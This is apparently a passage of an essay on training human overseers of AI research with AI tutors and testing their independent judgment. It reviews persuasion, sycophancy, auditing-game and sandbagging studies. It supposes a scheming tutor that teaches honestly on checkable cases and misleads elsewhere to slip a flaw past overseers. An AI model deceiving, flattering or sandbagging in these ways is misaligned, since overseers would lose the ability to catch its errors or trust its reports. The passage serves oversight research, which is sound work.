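Participants who noticed errors estimated on average that about 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17 percent, but they often failed to notice when a particular recommendation was wrong. An overseer who knew her AI tutor's exact error rate could also miss individual errors.

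*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a similar drift from a different laboratory. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were mostly sad or mostly happy. Half of the sets were mostly sad. After answering, participants saw the answer of an AI system that chose "sad" too often. The share of participants' own answers that were "sad" rose from about 50 percent before they saw the AI's answers to 61 percent in the last block.

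People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift, partly because the AI was more biased than the people. The label also mattered, since participants reached only 55 percent when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's. Relying more on an AI system can be sensible if it is usually better than people, but it also makes the system's errors more influential.

Accurate AI improved people's judgment in another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, in which participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. A biased algorithm, whose estimates were about 25 points too high, raised participants' estimates by only about two points, and by about five in a longer follow-up. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman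 and Sharot estimate that the two had equal influence.

These results suggest that people inherit some, but far from all, of an AI system's bias. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, the highest error rate after the AI was gone was 33 percent. If overseers missed that share of what the AI missed, about seven of the 20 flaws in the worked example would go unnoticed, rather than 16. But the participants in those experiments had a clear rule and could see the evidence. People could inherit much more of the bias if the AI also taught them the rule, as it would in alignment. They could also inherit less, because a course would last longer than a few minutes and could include corrections.

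### Persuasion

Overseers will also argue with AI systems about particular studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included tournament winners, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

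The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn large bonuses. They moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something nonpolitical. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much as the fundraisers for Save the Children.

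AI was more persuasive mainly because it could supply more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and they were also associated with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. Whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relationship to how many claims were false.

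This is a serious problem for AI tutoring, because trainees may feel they are learning a lot from explanations that are wrong. It also undermines the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list, the experts' arguments, since novices who use them to choose between experts will tend to side with the AI.

However, the AI systems had instructions to persuade, and the listeners were volunteers discussing British policy who had little reason to check anything. Overseers would have time, evidence and a duty to be suspicious. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. But someone taught by an AI every day would not have ten months for the effect to fade, and an overseer might have to approve a study the same afternoon she discussed it.

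AI systems can influence people without being told to persuade them. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that flattering answers are common across leading AI models and increase users' trust and dependence. A flattering tutor might tell a trainee that her reasoning is good when it is not, making her more confident and less likely to seek a second opinion.

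A developer could reduce the risk by having tutors write short messages and making trainees check the claims before continuing. This would slow the course, and speed is much of the reason for using AI tutors.

### A tutor that deliberately misleads

A misaligned AI tutor could give 199 good lessons and one that dismissed a particular warning sign. Its students would do well on most tests, and some would be better than anyone a human had taught. A commenter on Clymer's post about automated alignment research makes a related point, that a scheming AI could confine its bad behavior to a few actions while doing well on average.

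The worked example treats all flaws alike, so it does not capture this danger. A system trying to get a particular flaw past overseers would only have to make sure they missed that one. None of the experiments above involved a tutor with aims of its own, so the concern is based on argument rather than evidence.

### Using different tutors

One reply is that the tutor need not be related to the system under review. A developer could use models from several other companies to teach its overseers. This weakens the premise that the tutor and the researcher share errors.

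The benefit depends on how different the models are. In the worked example, the overseer misses 80 percent of the flawed studies her tutor misses and 5 percent of those it catches. If her tutor comes from another company and misses half of the 20 flawed studies that the AI reviewer missed, she misses an average of eight of those ten and 0.5 of the other ten. About 8.5 flawed studies then go undetected, compared with 16 when the reviewer was also her tutor. If the two models' misses were entirely unrelated, four would go undetected.

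Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their human graders may share biases, so agreement between the models may not be independent evidence that they are right. Clymer suggests a "parliament" of AI advisers that a single developer trains under slightly different conditions, but these advisers would probably vary even less. Disagreements between tutors would still show experienced people which questions need attention.

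The developer could instead use an older model that people understand better. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Goldman's tests also work better on an older model because it has a longer track record and has had more outside scrutiny. Using an older model weakens the first premise as it applies to the tutor and is probably the best protection against being deliberately misled.

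Using an older model as the tutor does much less to prevent honest mistakes. The older model may share training data with its successor, and may lack any information about the latest kinds of study. For basic material, the disadvantage of using an older model might be small, since stronger models were not clearly better tutors in the GRE trial.

### Teaching what people can check

A tutor could also stick to material that trainees can check, such as code and statistics. This weakens the premise that people pick up their teachers' errors, because trainees can rerun the work and find out that the tutor was wrong.

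But people who can check an answer don't always do so. Vicente and Matute's participants knew the rule and had the sample in front of them, and many still followed the AI. The course would have to require the check and take the result from a source other than the tutor. Limiting the tutor to checkable answers would also exclude the matters of judgment that overseers most need to learn.

Known-answer cases do the same for some questions that trainees cannot verify themselves, as a dipstick would for Roxanne's tank. A trainee who keeps getting the same kind of case wrong finds out that she has learned something false. The most informative cases are the ones the tutor gets wrong, because her results on them directly measure how much her errors overlap with the tutor's.

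These cases cover only questions that someone has already answered. A commenter on Clymer's post notes that an AI system may be able to tell original research from work that humans know how to evaluate. A misaligned tutor could then teach honestly where people know the answer and mislead them elsewhere. These cases are therefore much better at exposing honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

### Human teachers

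If experienced researchers taught judgment and AI taught only the background, overseers would no longer get most of their judgment from AI. This would address the circularity more directly than switching to a different AI tutor. But human mentors are scarce and would need their own training beforehand, and some may have absorbed an AI assistant's standards by using it daily.

Defenders of AI tutoring can correctly answer that human teachers also pass on errors, sometimes large ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence. They also think that carefully choosing and training human judges will probably not be enough to supervise the hardest research, because human judgment is limited. If people have to learn judgment from some teacher, and every possible teacher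 is fallible, it seems unfair to object only to AI tutors.

The reply weakens the argument as a general objection to AI tutors, but human and AI teachers still differ in two ways. A human mentor's mistakes are less likely to match those of the system under review, and different mentors make different mistakes. If three overseers each missed a fifth of the 20 flaws the AI reviewer missed, independently of one another, an average of only 0.16 flaws would get past all three. If one tutor had taught all three the same blind spots, the second and third might catch almost nothing that the first missed. In practice, the difference would be smaller, because alignment is a small field in which many researchers learned from the same people.

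AI systems can also exaggerate errors they learn from people. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the original participants classified faces as sad 53 percent of the time, and an AI system trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time. The exaggeration depended on how inconsistent the training answers were. When the answers were accurate apart from a small bias, the system only reproduced the bias, but when they were random with the same bias, it classified every face as sad. Experts disagree about alignment research, so AI systems trained on their judgments might exaggerate a small shared mistake and teach it to the next group of overseers. The experiment used a simple image classifier, and it is unknown whether current models exaggerate errors in judgments about research.

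However, a good AI tutor might make far fewer mistakes than the available people. Clymer asks only that AI systems reach better conclusions than people would, and he says that relying on mostly honest systems is no worse than relying on people. This standard is reasonable, and the circularity objection is much weaker when a developer has independent evidence that a tutor meets it.

### The circularity that remains

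Clymer's standard depends on the AI systems not being seriously misaligned, and overseers have to help decide whether they are. If those systems taught the overseers to detect dishonesty, a developer cannot use the overseers' approval to establish that the systems were honest. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from people who learned to judge research without the systems' help.

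A developer can use outside evidence to check what an AI tutor teaches about code, statistics and familiar kinds of flaws, and the tutoring is then no more circular than learning from a textbook with a few mistakes. Circularity remains a problem for interpretation, where using different tutors makes shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

AI-trained overseers still have some use despite the remaining circularity. In the worked example, they caught four of the 20 flawed studies that the AI reviewer approved. But a developer should not count their approval as a fully independent check, and it should also have some overseers who formed their judgment without the same tutors. How many it needs depends mainly on the share of flaws missed by the AI that AI-trained overseers also miss, which no published experiment on alignment research has yet measured.

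## Testing whether a quickly trained overseer can judge independently

After months with an AI tutor, a trainee will probably write fluent reviews and use the field's vocabulary correctly, even if she can't judge research herself. To test whether she can, a developer has to give her cases with known answers and score her responses in a way that separates her judgment from the AI's.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

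Suppose an AI adviser judges 100 studies and is right about 90. A trainee who always agrees with it also scores 90, but she catches none of its ten errors. A second trainee who judges alone scores only 85, but she is equally accurate whether or not the adviser is right, so she catches eight or nine of the ten errors.

The second trainee also disagrees with the adviser in 13 or 14 cases where the adviser is right, so most of her roughly 22 objections are mistaken. This matters less if an expert can settle the disputes. If the expert resolved all of them correctly, the developer would have the right verdict on 98 or 99 of the 100 studies. The first trainee disputes nothing, so the expert would not know which studies to check.

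Accuracy is still the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, and 16 of them reported the accuracy of final decisions. Several also asked participants how much they trusted the AI, but people can trust a system just because it agrees with them.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's and could then change their minds. This allows two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

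relative self-reliance = times she kept a correct verdict when the AI was wrong ÷ times she was right at first and the AI was wrong

relative AI reliance = times she switched to a correct AI verdict ÷ times she was wrong at first and the AI was right

The table gives invented results for the second trainee on 200 studies, with an adviser that is again right 90 percent of the time.

| Her first verdict | AI's verdict | Studies | Studies she got right in the end |
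|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 153 | 153 |
| Right | Wrong | 17 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 |

Her relative self-reliance is 7/17, or 41 percent, and her relative AI reliance is 24/27, or 89 percent. The advice raised her accuracy from 85 to 92 percent, better than the adviser's own 90. But after seeing the advice, she also accepted ten of the 17 errors she had found, which is not visible from her accuracy alone.

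Both measures leave out the last row, in which she and the AI make the same mistake. These cases are the most dangerous for an overseer, although a study of reliance can reasonably omit them because someone who already agrees with the AI has no advice to accept or reject. In the earlier example, the overseer trained by an AI missed 80 percent of the flaws that the AI missed. If the same were true here, 16 of the AI's 20 errors would be in the last row, and she could get a perfect score for relative self-reliance by keeping her initial answers on the other four. A developer also needs to count how many of the AI's errors she catches before she sees any advice.

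*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests also comparing against the best result possible from combining the person's own predictions with the AI's advice. If that result is hardly better than the AI's alone, her judgments add little to the AI's, and teaching her when to trust the AI would achieve almost nothing.

### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

A trainee could catch every flaw by rejecting every study. Psychologists who study detection therefore use two figures. The hit rate is the share of flawed studies that she rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound studies that she rejects. The sensitivity index, called d-prime, combines them:

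d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84.

If a trainee rejects 80 percent of flawed studies and 20 percent of sound ones, her d-prime is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. Another trainee who rejects 95 percent of flawed studies and 50 percent of sound ones has a d-prime of 1.64 − 0, or 1.64. The second trainee catches more flaws because she is more willing to reject any study, not because she is better at telling flawed studies from sound ones.

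A developer that fears an unsafe deployment more than a delay might still prefer the second trainee. But if a course has only made people more suspicious, the developer should not conclude that it has taught them to judge.

The sound studies in a test also need to be realistic. In an FAA experiment, 57 inspectors looked for planted flaws in composite aircraft panels. They averaged 0.4 false alarms each on panels of constant thickness and 4.0 on panels with complex shapes. If all the sound studies in a test were simple, a trainee would probably seem more reliable than she is.

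### How many cases a test needs

NASA requires 95 percent confidence that an inspector using a particular method finds at least 90 percent of cracks and other flaws of a given size in parts whose failure could kill a crew. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted test, which needs at least 29 flawed specimens.

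The test needs 29 flaws because someone with a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw has a 4.7 percent chance (0.9^29) of finding them all. With 28 flaws, that chance would be 5.2 percent, slightly above the 5 percent limit. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws. Showing that someone finds at least 95 percent of flaws takes 59 flaws without a miss.

These tests would fail many good overseers, as the last column of the table shows.

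| What passing shows, with 95% confidence | Flawed studies | Misses allowed | Chance of passing for someone who really catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| She catches at least 80% | 50 | 5 | 96% |
| She catches at least 90% | 29 | 0 | 23% |
| She catches at least 90% | 46 | 1 | 32% |
| She catches at least 95% | 59 | 0 | 5% |

A test would need about 200 flawed studies to give the same person a four-in-five chance of meeting the 90 percent standard. A developer with few cases might do better to aim for an 80 percent standard instead. All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If ten studies contain the same mistake, the developer may learn little more from them than from one.

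NASA also measures false alarms. Koshti and colleagues say that producing 29 suitable flaws is often difficult, even for metal parts. They offer a method that needs fewer, but it works only for instruments whose signal increases with flaw size. An overseer's verdict that a study is sound or unsound provides no such signal. NASA also publishes standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods, so many inspectors don't have to take the test, but alignment has no equivalent.

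Test cases with known answers are especially scarce in alignment, where experts often disagree about the answers. Someone who creates a case by planting a flaw in a study must also check that the study has no other flaws. The case becomes useless for testing once its answer is known to the people being tested.

Flaws that the AI adviser missed are particularly hard to collect, because they get rarer as AI improves. To find 29 flawed studies that the adviser missed, a developer needs 145 flawed studies if the adviser misses 20 percent of them, and 580 if it misses 5 percent.

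Finding out whether a trainee mostly repeats the AI's mistakes takes far fewer cases. Suppose the independent overseer and the AI-trained overseer from the earlier example must each catch at least six of ten flaws that the AI missed. The independent overseer, who catches 80 percent of such flaws, would pass about 97 percent of the time, while the AI-trained overseer, who catches 20 percent, would pass less than 1 percent of the time. Ten well-chosen cases could therefore expose serious dependence on the AI, although they could not show that anyone was an excellent judge.

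### Reactor operators, pilots and airport screeners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who run American reactors. According to its *Examination Schedule and Results*, an operator must both score at least 80 percent on a 75-question written exam and pass an operating test. A high written score does not make up for failing the operating test. Similarly, an overseer's knowledge of alignment should not make up for poor verdicts.

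Operators must also keep proving their competence. An NRC inspection procedure requires an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam every two years. The regulations also call for refresher training in continuous cycles of at most two years. A two-year cycle would be too slow for overseers, who might face several new generations of AI in that time.

Airline pilots also return to the simulator for checks, usually every six or twelve months. But a check limited to the standard drills would have missed the weakness that the Boeing 747 experiment found.

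Many airports test baggage screeners during their ordinary work by adding false images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags. The software tells the screener whether she caught each one, which gives her feedback she would otherwise almost never get, because real bombs are so rare. Testing people at work also avoids a problem with exams. People tend to miss more when there is little to find, so a trainee who does well on an exam where half the studies are flawed may do worse at work if nearly all the studies there are sound.

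However, it takes a long time to judge one person this way. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results for each screener and using a large library of images that represent the real threats. If an overseer reviewed 20 studies a week and one of them had a planted flaw, she would need 29 weeks to see 29 flaws. In three months she would see about 13, and catching them all would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that she catches at least 79 percent of such flaws.

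Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the false images also look artificial, which could make the tests less effective. Studies with planted flaws could have the same problem if the editing left traces.

### Reviewers who received papers with inserted errors

The medical journal BMJ has run a test much closer to an overseer's work. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned the journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, then had them assess papers with deliberately inserted errors.

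Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed the results for 607 reviewers. Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in a paper, and on the two later papers they averaged 2.71 and 3.0. These counts may understate the reviewers' ability, because someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for seven more. But the reviewers who did not reject the papers had found fewer errors. Fewer than 40 percent of them noticed that the randomization was biased, compared with more than 60 percent of those who rejected the papers.

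Training helped a little at first. ASAPbio, a nonprofit that promotes openness in scientific publishing, reports that trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but this advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All the papers had serious errors, so rejecting them was reasonable, but the trial could not show whether training would also make reviewers more likely to reject sound papers.

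Other evidence is similar. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve the quality of their reports, although the results varied a good deal. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers to review once they have started reviewing.

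This is discouraging for a developer that plans to give researchers from other fields a short course just before they become overseers. But the BMJ's training was brief, and an AI tutor could provide months of practice with feedback on every case. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* argues that longer, more structured programs might have lasting effects, and suggests using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers find problems.

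### Models with hidden flaws

Alignment researchers have their own version of such tests, called auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team investigates it without knowing what the flaw is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend. The investigators can learn the right answer afterward, so these games are also good practice.

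*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do during a test. The investigators received five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. The models could also have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might cause false alarms. Given 160 person-hours, the investigators flagged all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger, so they classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

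The investigators included professional researchers who had prepared their methods in advance, so a trainee who failed the same game would not necessarily be worse than today's experts. The game also took 48 hours per model. At that rate, testing 29 sandbagging models would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 weeks of full-time work, not counting any harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team are too few for statistical guarantees.

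Their scoring rules would still be useful in a test for overseers. To win clearly, the investigators had to give every sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and every harmless model at most 50 percent. They also had to provide evidence that a referee could follow. These rules make it hard to win by guessing or by suspecting every model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The study used an AI investigator instead of human ones, partly because human experts are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer. With ten guesses per model, the investigator found the hidden behavior 35.5 percent of the time using ordinary chat and 58.0 percent of the time with the best additional tool.

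These models could be a ready-made exam, but anyone can learn the list of behaviors. A person who memorized all 14 and guessed ten at random would name the correct one 71 percent of the time without examining any model. A developer would have the same problem if it reused its test cases or let the tutor see them.

How easily investigators find a planted flaw also depends on how researchers created it. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2 percent on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how they were trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with planted biases in a medical setting. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an AI auditor found it, with a correlation of 0.79. A trainee's high score could therefore mean only that the flaws were easy to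 find.

Sheshadri and colleagues think real misalignment might be harder to detect because its effects on a model could be more diffuse. But Taylor and colleagues say their models might be harder to detect than ones that start sandbagging by accident. A developer could at least use flaws from several sources and keep some kinds out of the course. If trainees did much worse on the excluded kinds, they would probably also struggle with a flaw that nobody had anticipated.

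### Who examines the examiners

All these tests depend on the answers being right, and experts make mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a data analysis problem whose official solution left out two samples that the instructions had not mentioned. Human experts missed the discrepancy, but all five AI models in the study caught it. If each answer in a 29-case test had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a perfect overseer would have a 77 percent chance of disagreeing with at least one. Trainees should therefore be able to challenge an answer, and examiners should be willing to change it.

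AI systems could help examiners find such mistakes, but a system that shares a blind spot with the AI tutor would tend to confirm the tutor's wrong answers.

Examiners also need to be independent. The NRC once prepared all the initial licensing exams for reactor operators itself or through contractors. In its guidance on exam writing, the NRC explains that letting plants prepare the exams raised concerns about independence and security, so it restricted which staff could take part. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) is the current version of its detailed rules for examiners. An AI developer that trained and tested its own overseers would have a similar conflict of interest, especially if it could not release its next model until enough of them passed.

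Outside examiners would also have to prove their competence, and so would whoever tested them. This regress can end with test questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's judgment. For example, an examiner can show that a planted coding error matters by running the experiment with and without it. Similarly, the people who trained a model to hide a bias know what they trained it to do, and can test whether the training worked.

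This method can't settle interpretive questions, such as whether ten studies justify a deployment. The test could include only questions that several experts, working separately, answered the same way, but this would leave out the questions on which overseers most need good judgment. Like ShadowBox, it would also reward overseers for agreeing with the experts even when the experts are wrong.

### A proposed test

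The following design is a proposal, and nobody has tried it. It combines the most useful features of these precedents.

1. People who do not teach the course prepare 50 flawed studies and 50 sound ones, some of them complicated. Two experts confirm each answer separately. Ten of the flawed studies are ones that the AI adviser approved, and some contain kinds of flaw that the course did not cover.
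2. The trainee reviews all 100 without AI. She estimates the probability that each is flawed, gives a verdict and explains any flaw she finds. She passes if she misses no more than five flawed studies and rejects no more than five sound ones. Someone who made the same mistakes as the AI would miss ten and fail.
3. She then reviews other studies, giving her own verdict before she sees the AI's advice. The AI makes about as many errors as it does in ordinary use. Examiners record which of its errors she catches at first and which she still rejects after seeing its advice.
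4. She investigates a few models in an auditing game, some of them harmless. Examiners who do not know how she was taught assess her evidence.
5. Experienced researchers and people who trained without AI take the same tests. If the experienced researchers do no better than beginners, the tests are probably measuring the wrong thing.
6. She takes new tests every six months and whenever a new generation of AI arrives. Between tests, her ordinary work includes occasional studies with planted flaws.

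At two hours per study, the first 100 reviews would take five weeks, so the initial tests could fit into the three months allowed in the earlier timing calculation, but the six-month retest could not. A developer in a hurry would have to put new overseers to work before it knew whether their skill would last. In the meantime, it could have an experienced overseer check their approvals, as qualified controllers did for trainees after the 1981 strike.
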